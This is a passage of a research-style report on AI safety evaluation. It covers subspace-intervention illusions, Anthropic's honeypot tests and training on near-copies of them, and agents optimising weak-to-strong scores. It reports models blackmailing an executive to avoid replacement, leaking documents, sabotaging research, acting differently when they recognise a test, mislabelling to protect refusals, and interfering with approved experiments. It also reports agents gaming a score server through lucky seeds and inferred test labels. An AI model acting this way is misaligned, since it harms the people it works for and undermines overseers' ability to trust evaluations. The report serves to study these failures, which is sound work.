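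Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that such a subspace is not necessarily spurious, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Geiger also co-wrote the paper they were replying to. A network may write a variable along one direction while later layers read only a component of that direction. The genuine subspace then also has a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part doesn't prove that the subspace is an illusion. The disagreement is partly about which definition of causation to use.

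*Parasite Features* gives examples that are harder to defend. Suppose one direction in a network separates two kinds of input, and another steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that when the inputs form tight, well-separated clusters, an invertible linear map can join the two directions even if the network never connects them. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

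They trained such a map on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to fit an absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. On held-out sentences, swapping the supposed variable strongly shifted the model between "is" and "are". A control using an untrained network would probably not have exposed the problem, because an untrained network has no direction that controls verbs.

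This rule is implausible, but the same thing happened with a plausible one. In two-digit addition, an algorithm might store whether to carry a one. If the model adds 27 and 64 but receives the "no carry" value from 18 + 11, it should answer 81 instead of 91. The team could not find this variable in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with rotations alone, but apparently found it with the slightly more flexible map. However, the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable. When the team deleted the two dimensions found with the map, accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Deletion tests are not conclusive, because language models can compensate for missing parts, but the team could also make the same carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which would not happen in any sensible method of addition.

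### Learned effects larger than the whole

Some studies report how far a swap moves the output, as well as whether the answer changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) noticed in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, by this measure, swapping a learned part of a hidden state often has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. In one published study, swapping a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for swapping the whole state.

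For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts provably add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. On film reviews, DAS found a direction in the last hidden state of a small Qwen model that moved the output 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input did, so the remaining directions must have contributed roughly −2.0 times the effect of the full replacement.

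The usual DAS objective favours such directions because it keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Copying the whole state requires no training, so it is an easy-to-compute reference for any learned effect. IIA often does not show the excess because it depends only on which answer ranks first.

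Swaps can also create hidden states that the network would not normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases from those in which the unusual state activates a hidden pathway. Tests on new inputs may miss the harmful cases, because a swap can activate the same pathway on those inputs too.

These objections matter less if the aim is to control a model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes subspaces learned from a description of how a swap should change the model's answers, with the expected answers taken from the model itself. A version trained for steering produced the answer the researchers had chosen for 94.8% of held-out requests. This is direct evidence that the subspace can control the model's answers on such requests, but it does not show that the model uses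 the same subspace when nobody intervenes.

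## Safety training on scenarios that resemble the safety test

Developers also test safety with honeypot evaluations, in which they stage scenarios where a model could misbehave and count how often it does. A developer who dislikes the result can train the model on similar scenarios until the count falls. Anthropic compared this approach with training on very different material. Both produced equally good test scores, but only the different material also improved the model's behaviour in a broader assessment.

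### The 2025 honeypots

The best-known honeypots come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In the blackmail scenario, a model managing email for a fictional company reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon with a model that has different goals, and that he is having an affair. Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the replacement, for example by implying that the people who could overrule the executive were unreachable. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80. In a second scenario, models could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival company.

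Anthropic varied two possible motives: a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans. Without either motive, no model blackmailed anyone, and a model leaked documents in only one run. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

The score is meant as an early warning that a model working with little supervision may choose serious harm over failing at its goal. It does not estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no real case. Because the warning is about a broad tendency, the score is useful only if a model's behaviour in a few invented companies predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

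Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes two scenarios that the company added later. The model can sabotage a competing AI's research in one and frame a user for serious crimes in the other. Earlier Claude models and several competitors' models misbehaved in these as well.

### Training on near-copies of the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and averaged their rates of misbehaviour on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Sonnet 4 could not have read about the blackmail scenario, because Anthropic had pretrained it before publishing the study. Without further training, it misbehaved in 22% of runs.

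The first dataset was designed to resemble the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model responded to them, and an AI judge removed the responses in which the model chose the unethical option. The researchers then trained the model to imitate about 10,000 of the remaining responses. Although every example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test, misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

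The researchers next improved the responses by having the model write them under a system prompt that told it to think carefully about its role, act openly and respect established rules. They deleted this prompt before training. The new responses more often discussed the ethics of the choice, whereas many earlier ones had simply ignored the unethical option. Training on the best version cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

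In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, because people who know the grid should decide, and suggests what they should find out first.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
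|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues state in their introduction that the advice data reduced misbehaviour to zero, but their detailed results imply about 1%.

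### Why equal scores were unequal evidence

Anthropic also has a broader assessment. An AI auditor plays the user and simulates tools in a wide range of scenarios, and another model grades the transcripts. Petri is an open-source tool based on the same method. On an older version of this assessment, training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared.

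The honeypot scores alone gave some reason to expect this. Suppose there is an even chance that a training method improves behaviour broadly, and that a broad improvement would produce a low honeypot score 95% of the time. Training on near-copies of the honeypots could also produce a low score without a broad improvement, say 80% of the time, because the model only has to learn how to respond to this kind of scenario. A low score then raises the probability of a broad improvement from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) = 54%. If training on advice would produce a low score without a broad improvement only 10% of the time, the same score raises the probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10) = 90%. These percentages are invented, but a low score is stronger evidence after training on dissimilar data whenever such data are less likely to lower the score without a broad improvement.

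Training on near-copies of the test can also leave a developer worse off. Anthropic had learned from the honeypots that something was wrong with its Claude 4 models. If training removes the misbehaviour from the test without fixing the underlying fault, the risk remains and the developer has lost a way of detecting it. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

The better result on the broader assessment may be due to the quality of the advice responses rather than to distance from the test. Claude had rewritten every advice response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. Rewriting the near-copies in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

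The advice data were also closer to the test than they seem. The model that wrote the dilemmas had first received a summary of the fault that worried Anthropic, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers also tried many datasets and used the honeypots to compare them. Selecting a dataset this way cannot explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it means the honeypots were no longer a fully independent check. The broader assessment is better evidence, although Anthropic normally uses Claude models to run and grade it.

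Direct training can be the right choice for a narrow fault. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a specific jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. If the developer claims only that this jailbreak no longer works, they can test that claim on fresh examples of it. They should also check that the model has not begun to refuse harmless requests that look similar. Success on this jailbreak would be weak evidence that the model resists others. Anthropic regards blackmail in the honeypots as a symptom of a much broader fault, so this argument for direct training does not apply to it.

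### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 honeypot runs. Opus 4.5 also scored almost perfectly, but according to Anthropic's system card, its training included no prompts resembling the honeypots. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

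This comparison is consistent with the experiment on Sonnet 4 but is weaker evidence, because the two released models differ in size, age and many other parts of their training. Anthropic's published results also show that a model trained on near-copies of the test scenarios can improve broadly. On the main measure of misbehaviour in the broader assessment, Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4, and Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's best model before Opus 4.5. When Anthropic ran a version of Petri with graders from three developers, Opus 4.5 led on safety, with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 close behind. Other changes in training may have produced these gains.

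Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence than the later ones because that model was trained on scenarios similar to the test.

### Safety training that does not reach the test

Training data can also be too different from the test to help. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety data consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues say this had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat, but it did not stop the models from misbehaving as agents. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of the safety training on a small model, misbehaviour on the agentic tests fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Good results in chat were therefore poor evidence of how a model would behave with access to a company's email.

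The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chats, without changing the users' requests or giving the model any reason to use the tools. Performance on the honeypots then improved faster, by a small but significant margin. The advice data were also mostly simple chats, so format cannot be the only thing that matters.

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts that resembled the honeypots even less. These were documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them written to target the honeypots. Training on a large set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

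OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported less encouraging results. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. OpenAI made three versions of a model similar to its o4-mini. It midtrained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose to behave badly, and skipped this stage for the third. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, but gave them no safety training.

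OpenAI tested the models on progressively less familiar material:

- On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, the model trained on good behaviour did best and the one trained on bad behaviour did worst. Some of these questions had served as starting points for the training documents. The differences were smaller on questions based on a textbook.
- On five of seven chat evaluations, the models trained on good and bad behaviour had similar scores. On one of the other two, the model trained on bad behaviour did better.
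- On agentic tests, which included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly.

A developer who reported only the multiple-choice results would have concluded that the training worked.

In OpenAI's version of the blackmail test, the model trained on documents about good AI behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about bad behaviour, but both did substantially better than the model trained on neither. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on documents that deal with AI misbehaviour, whether or not the AI in them misbehaves. Anthropic compared its first set of stories with no stories, so the same effect could account for some of its gain. Documents about badly behaved AIs would have been a useful control.

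The two studies used different models and documents, and only Anthropic then added training aimed at harmlessness, so the studies do not contradict each other. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and suggests trying documents that teach a model its own specification, which is close to what Anthropic did.

### Models that recognise the test

A model may also score well on a honeypot because it recognises the test. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. It resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in an evaluation (64.8% of 500 runs) and in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real (21.4% of the 500). This is only a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

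Training a model on honeypots could make it more alert to them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes unprompted evaluation awareness, where a model mentions being tested without being asked, from prompted awareness, its ability to tell tests from real use when asked. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 16.6% of its outputs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Its training had apparently made it more likely to raise the possibility of a test, but when asked, it was no better than earlier models at telling tests from real use.

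Apollo Research found less deception in Sonnet 4.5 than in comparison models, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognized the tests. In Apollo's tests, Sonnet 4.5 clearly referred to being evaluated 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

Using a sparse autoencoder, Anthropic found that features for fake or suspicious content became more active on honeypot prompts over the course of Sonnet 4.5's training. When researchers suppressed internal directions associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often, mainly by going along with harmful requests. Even in the worst case, it misbehaved no more than Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, and in most versions of the experiment it misbehaved less. Anthropic concludes that test recognition explains only part of the improvement over the older models.

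Anthropic left near-copies of the safety tests out of Opus 4.5's training, but the model still ended up mentioning tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. An early version mentioned them less often, but the rate rose during training. Anthropic suspects that one cause was training the model to think about the motives behind users' prompts. Training data may therefore teach a model to suspect a honeypot even when the data look nothing like one.

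Recognising a test seemed to affect Opus 4.5's behaviour less. Suppressing this recognition did not change the results for research sabotage or framing. Blackmail increased slightly under some interventions, but not when the researchers suppressed random features instead. Even so, Anthropic no longer uses these honeypots as its main evidence about harmful behaviour by agents, because the model so often suspects that they are tests.

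Researchers disagree about how much a model's remarks about being tested matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

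A model can also recognise a test without intending to deceive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to features peculiar to tests from one that behaves well in tests so that it can pursue different aims elsewhere. The two look the same within the test, and a low score is a poor guide to how either behaves outside it.

### Scenarios tuned until models misbehave

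Anthropic also optimised its 2025 honeypot scenarios, repeatedly revising the prompts to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave more often. Some of the wording may therefore exploit quirks of those two models, and a newer model without these quirks would score better even if it were no safer. The fall from 96% for Opus 4 to zero for later models would then somewhat overstate the real improvement. Quirks cannot explain most of the original result, because many models from other developers also resorted to blackmail at high rates. The training experiments are less affected, since they compared versions of Sonnet 4, which was not used to tune the prompts.

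Järviniemi and colleagues had to tune their scenarios too. To guard against circular analysis, they drew scenarios and models at random. They also measured how misbehaviour changed with the scenario instead of relying on its absolute rate. They independently varied 12 features of 11 scenarios, such as a threat to the AI, a conflict of goals or the date, and collected about 629,000 responses from 23 models. They registered their research questions in advance.

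A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may care little about its survival, or it may avoid interfering with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when a threat does not look like a shutdown. It helps to measure how the model's behaviour changes depending on whether its actions can affect the outcome. Similarly, a fall in misbehaviour from 22% to 1% after safety training does not show which tendency the training changed.

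Giving the AI a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, had the expected effect in 92% of the cases where there was a clear effect. Whether misbehaving would achieve the AI's aim made much less difference. The researchers take this as some evidence that prominent details in the story influenced the models more than the consequences of their actions, though the scenarios described those consequences less conspicuously.

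This fits Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original failures. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a version of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, a honeypot score partly measures which role a model thinks it is playing, and that role might be different in an ordinary office.

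Writing new scenarios is another way to check whether safety training has worked more broadly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) introduced new scenarios after newer Claude models had largely stopped using blackmail. In one, an AI agent at a research laboratory objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Opus 4.5 stopped or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 did so in 13, though both told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11.

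In another scenario, models had to label whether an AI had followed its instructions. The AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said developers would use this label to discourage such refusals in future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said they would use the "compliant" label this way instead, it was wrong only 3.3% of the time.

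A near-perfect score on the old honeypots did not rule out other unauthorised behaviour. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the new rates to rank models, because they had again tuned the scenarios to particular models, including Opus 4.5. Also, with only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaves could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The labelling result is more robust, because the researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed only the stated use of the labels.

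## AI agents that optimise a weak-to-strong training score

In the honeypot studies, people tuned the scenarios and chose the training data. AI agents can now do this kind of tuning themselves and ask for a score after every attempt. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine such agents had almost completely solved a training problem, as measured by the score they were optimising. Their best method also worked well on a second task and moderately well on a third, but another of their methods brought no clear gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

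### Weak-to-strong supervision

People can only train a model with their own judgements if they can tell good behaviour from bad. They may not be able to do this for a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with two existing models, a weak one in the role of the human supervisor and a stronger one in the role of the future AI. The experiment has three steps:

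1. Train the weak model, or teacher, on examples with true labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Train the strong model, or student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The usual metric is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher has an accuracy of 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that copied all its teacher's answers would score 0, and one that was less accurate than its teacher would score below 0.

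A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model because it has often already learned the relevant concepts, so the labels only have to indicate which one to use. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Rewarding GPT-4 for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward modelling.

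A PGR is hard to interpret without the accuracies used to calculate it. In one test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the teacher scored 68.17% and the ceiling was 72.15%, so each percentage point of student accuracy changed PGR by about 0.25. One method reached 71.14%, a PGR of 0.75, while another reached 67.03%, a PGR of −0.29. If the gap between teacher and ceiling had been 20 points, the same difference in accuracy between the two methods would have changed PGR by only about 0.2.

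A method's PGR can also rise because of improvements unrelated to weak supervision. Suppose that averaging several trained copies adds 2 points to any model's accuracy. Applying this only to the student in the first example raises PGR from 0.75 to 17/20 = 0.85. Applying it to both the student and the ceiling raises PGR only to 17/22 = 0.77.

### The April 2026 experiment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers was better. Half of the test data's sources were also used for training, and the other half were two separate reward-model benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

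Each agent worked in its own computing environment, from which the researchers had removed all true labels. It could propose ideas, write code, train models and share its findings with the other agents. It could also submit predictions for the test examples to a remote server as often as it liked, and the server returned a PGR each time.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction helped considerably. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

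This is not a direct comparison of research ability, because the two people were adapting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. Still, earlier work by EleutherAI, an open research group, gives some reason to take the baseline seriously. The group tried several modifications of weak-to-strong training with the same small teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, and none consistently improved the results across 21 datasets.

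Many of the agents' methods are understandable and could plausibly work. One that reached 0.93 starts with contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. It gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agree. It then adjusts the student so that its predictions are confident and don't depend on which of the two answers comes first. Finally, it averages 16 trained copies. With contrast-consistent search alone, the probe can learn a property other than truth, but here the teacher's labels provide a second source of information.

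### How the test set became a validation set

The agents never trained on the test labels, but they used their test scores to decide what to try next, so they in effect selected their methods on the test set. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their test set "a validation set with an OOD split" (OOD means out-of-distribution). They did not report the winning method's score on chat comparisons that the agents had never been scored on.

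*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* shows with random data how using held-out examples to build a classifier can inflate its score on them. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out examples and 50% on fresh ones.

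An analyst can overfit to a test set using scores alone, without seeing any test examples. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50% and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 yes-or-no test questions, a vote based on 1,000 random submissions would score about 61%, but would still do no better than chance on new questions.

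Ordinary research rarely exploits scores this efficiently. Models were less accurate on new test sets collected for two heavily used image benchmarks, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports similar results for Claude agents on eight datasets, one of them for reward modelling. The agents received exact validation scores for up to several hundred attempts per task, but their validation scores stayed close to their scores on a holdout set for which they received no feedback.

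The result changed when Bertran and colleagues told the agents to maximise the validation score by any means and let them read the validation examples. For some tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation sets or added wrong labels to make overfitting easier. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Anthropic's agents worked under conditions between these two, since they could not read the test labels but could get unlimited exact scores, and some found ways to misuse those scores.

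### Higher scores without better supervision

The agents raised their scores in several ways that had little to do with learning from a weak teacher. For mathematics problems, the most common proposed answer was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher and pick that one. For code, an agent grouped the solutions by which language model had apparently written them and worked out which groups tended to be right. Other agents ran the code on tests they had written, which is a sensible way to check code but uses neither the teacher nor what the student knows.

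Some agents exploited chance by training the same method with many random seeds and keeping the version with the best test score. They used that version to train the next generation of models, and repeated the selection in each generation.

Agents also compared the scores of nearly identical submissions to infer the labels of the five test examples they were least sure about. In a test set of 1,000 examples, correcting five answers would add at most half a percentage point of accuracy, so this trick alone could not have produced a PGR of 0.97. But an agent that repeats it many times could gain much more.

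None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, even though they had tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data, for instance by balancing right and wrong code solutions at every level of difficulty. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks. The researchers also ran the main search on chat comparisons because these were harder to exploit than mathematics or code. These precautions make the 0.97 more credible, but they only cover tricks that somebody noticed.

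An out-of-distribution test did not reliably catch the shortcuts. The mathematics test used questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition, and the code test used harder problems from the same collection as the training data. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on these questions. New questions expose a shortcut only if they lack the pattern it relies on. For example, the most common answer may usually be right in both the old and new sets.

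Limiting submissions helped only at an extremely strict limit of about 10 across hundreds of hours of work. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. This makes sense for tricks that rely on patterns in the data, because an agent can find a pattern by analysing the examples and then needs only one submission to confirm that it works.

### Which statistical guarantees would apply

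Statisticians have designed several ways to reuse a test set safely by limiting how much each reported score reveals about the test labels. Blum and Hardt's Ladder announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 submissions can make the worst-case error 10 times as large with ordinary scoring, but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about a fifth. The margin would also have stopped the agents from inferring individual labels, because changing one submitted answer moves the score too little to trigger a new announcement.

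Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version in which the agent learns only whether its latest model beat the previous best. The agents did as well on all eight datasets as agents that received exact scores, so the restriction cost them little or nothing. It also gives a guarantee for classification accuracy. If an agent may make at most T submissions and the server stops after a fixed number of improvements, then with high probability the error of the score at the j-th improvement is at most

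ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n )

Here n is the number of test examples, N_j is the number of possible sequences of answers up to that improvement, and δ_j is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions, at most 7 improvements and an overall failure chance of 5%, the bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A longer search, with 1,000 submissions and 30 improvements, loosens the bound to about 12 points at the last improvement. If the gap between teacher and ceiling were 20 points, that would allow an error of about 0.6 in PGR. Bertran and colleagues also use a sharper formula that can halve the bound when accuracy is high.

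Neither guarantee applied to the April experiment, because the server returned an unlimited number of exact scores. If Anthropic had used the Ladder, it would have had to treat the nine agents as one competitor, since they shared their findings. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so nine separate accounts would need about nine times as many as one. Running all submissions through one Ladder would avoid this increase.

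Thresholdout, the method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, would have been less suitable. It compares a result on the training data with the one on the held-out data and reveals a noisy held-out value only if the two differ. Each disclosure uses up part of a fixed budget. Anthropic's agents had no true training labels, so their accuracy estimates would often have been wrong, and they would probably have exhausted the budget quickly.

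Even a perfectly enforced guarantee would have covered only new examples from the same sources. It would have ruled out most of the benefit of lucky seeds and inferred labels, but a pattern such as "the most common answer is usually right" would also hold for those examples. A method that relied on such a pattern could therefore have met the guarantee without solving the problem.

The same limit applies to another check by Bertran and colleagues. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a short description of a method, but no access to the validation set, and asked it to reproduce the result. With descriptions of up to 128 tokens, failure to reproduce the result flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and only 6 of the other 64. This would be a good test for lucky seeds, but a fresh agent could easily reproduce the mathematics shortcut because it fits in one short sentence.

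### Transfer to mathematics and code

To find out whether the methods had solved more than the chat task, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried them on increasingly different problems.

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat comparisons | Nothing, since the agents had used these scores | PGR 0.97 for the best method |
| Mathematics | Task and data | PGR 0.94 for the best method, 0.75 for the second-best |
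| Code | Task and data | PGR 0.47 for the best method; the second-best made matters worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Student model, data and training system | 0.5 points for another top method, within noise |

For mathematics and code, the models had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. The researchers could adjust numerical settings such as the learning rate, but they could not add or remove parts of a method. The mathematics result is the best evidence that the agents found a real improvement. A method that scored well on chat because of lucky seeds or inferred labels would not have had the same advantage on mathematics. The agents also could not have designed the method around shortcuts in the mathematics data, because they developed it on chat comparisons.

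The best method's score on code was about half its score on the other two tasks, but still double the human baseline. The second-best method failed on code, probably because it relies heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. How well a method transfers therefore seems to depend on which of the student's abilities it uses.

These tests cover only two methods and use the same teacher and student models as before. Adjusting the settings may also have raised the scores slightly. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) confirms that a change of data can be enough to undo a gain. It reports that strong reward models trained on weak preference labels can look successful on data like their training data and then fail on other preference datasets. Limiting how far training moved the strong models' internal representations improved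 transfer.

Burns and colleagues had also checked their results against true labels many times while developing their methods, but they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of this process. The April experiment similarly held out tasks, but it had no held-out pair of models until the researchers tried Sonnet 4.

### Transfer to a production model

For the production test, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, then uses this and the strong model's own preferences to correct the labels before training. They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise.

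Anthropic's summary calls the method tested in production the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production. But the technical report identifies the tested method as the one that scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore has no published test at production scale.

The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit what Sonnet 4 knew. They had asked the model to choose between answers A and B with a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Letting it reason first might have given a stronger signal, but they did not try this. Their explanation is plausible, since the method cannot work without a useful signal from the strong model. But the trial also changed the models, the data and the training system, and any of these could have affected the result.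 The gain of 0.5 points was within noise, so the method may still have an effect, but a high PGR on two small models was not enough to predict a clear improvement in production.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several datasets during the search and then testing the agents' methods on new ones. Using several datasets makes it harder to succeed with a trick that works on only one, but the agents' scores on those datasets become validation scores, so only the new datasets provide an independent check. In a later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a separate evaluator kept the held-out data away from the agents.

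PGR will also be harder to use with future systems because it requires true labels. If people cannot judge a model's work, they cannot calculate the ceiling or the student's real accuracy. They would have to develop methods on problems with known answers and then judge whether the methods will carry over. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the April experiment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* as an example of agents optimising alignment metrics, and argue that people still have to make that judgement at this stage. They warn that agents trained for human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

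## AI agents that optimise safety benchmarks, with tests held back

Four months after the weak-to-strong experiment, researchers working with Anthropic again gave AI agents a score to optimise, but this time withheld several tests from them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small language models out of ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Scores rose for all ten, and the withheld tests mostly confirmed the gains. The most ambitious experiment, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 itself, had weaker checks because the agent optimised the audit that had been the final test for the small models.

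### Five layers of testing

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes to a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. A method could train the small model on its own answers but not on text from a larger model, so an agent could not teach the small model to imitate Claude.

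*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the current version of the study, describes five layers of testing:

- **Optimised benchmarks.** Three to five benchmarks for each failure supplied the score. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores but never saw the test questions. They also submitted trained models instead of answers, so they could not infer individual labels as some agents had in April.
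- **A hidden benchmark.** One more benchmark for each failure tested the same kind of misbehaviour on different material. Only a separate evaluator could read it.
- **Capability checks.** Tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval) disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model.
- **Petri audits.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked with the model for one, three or five turns, and graded its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.
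- **Larger models.** The researchers repeated the chosen method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

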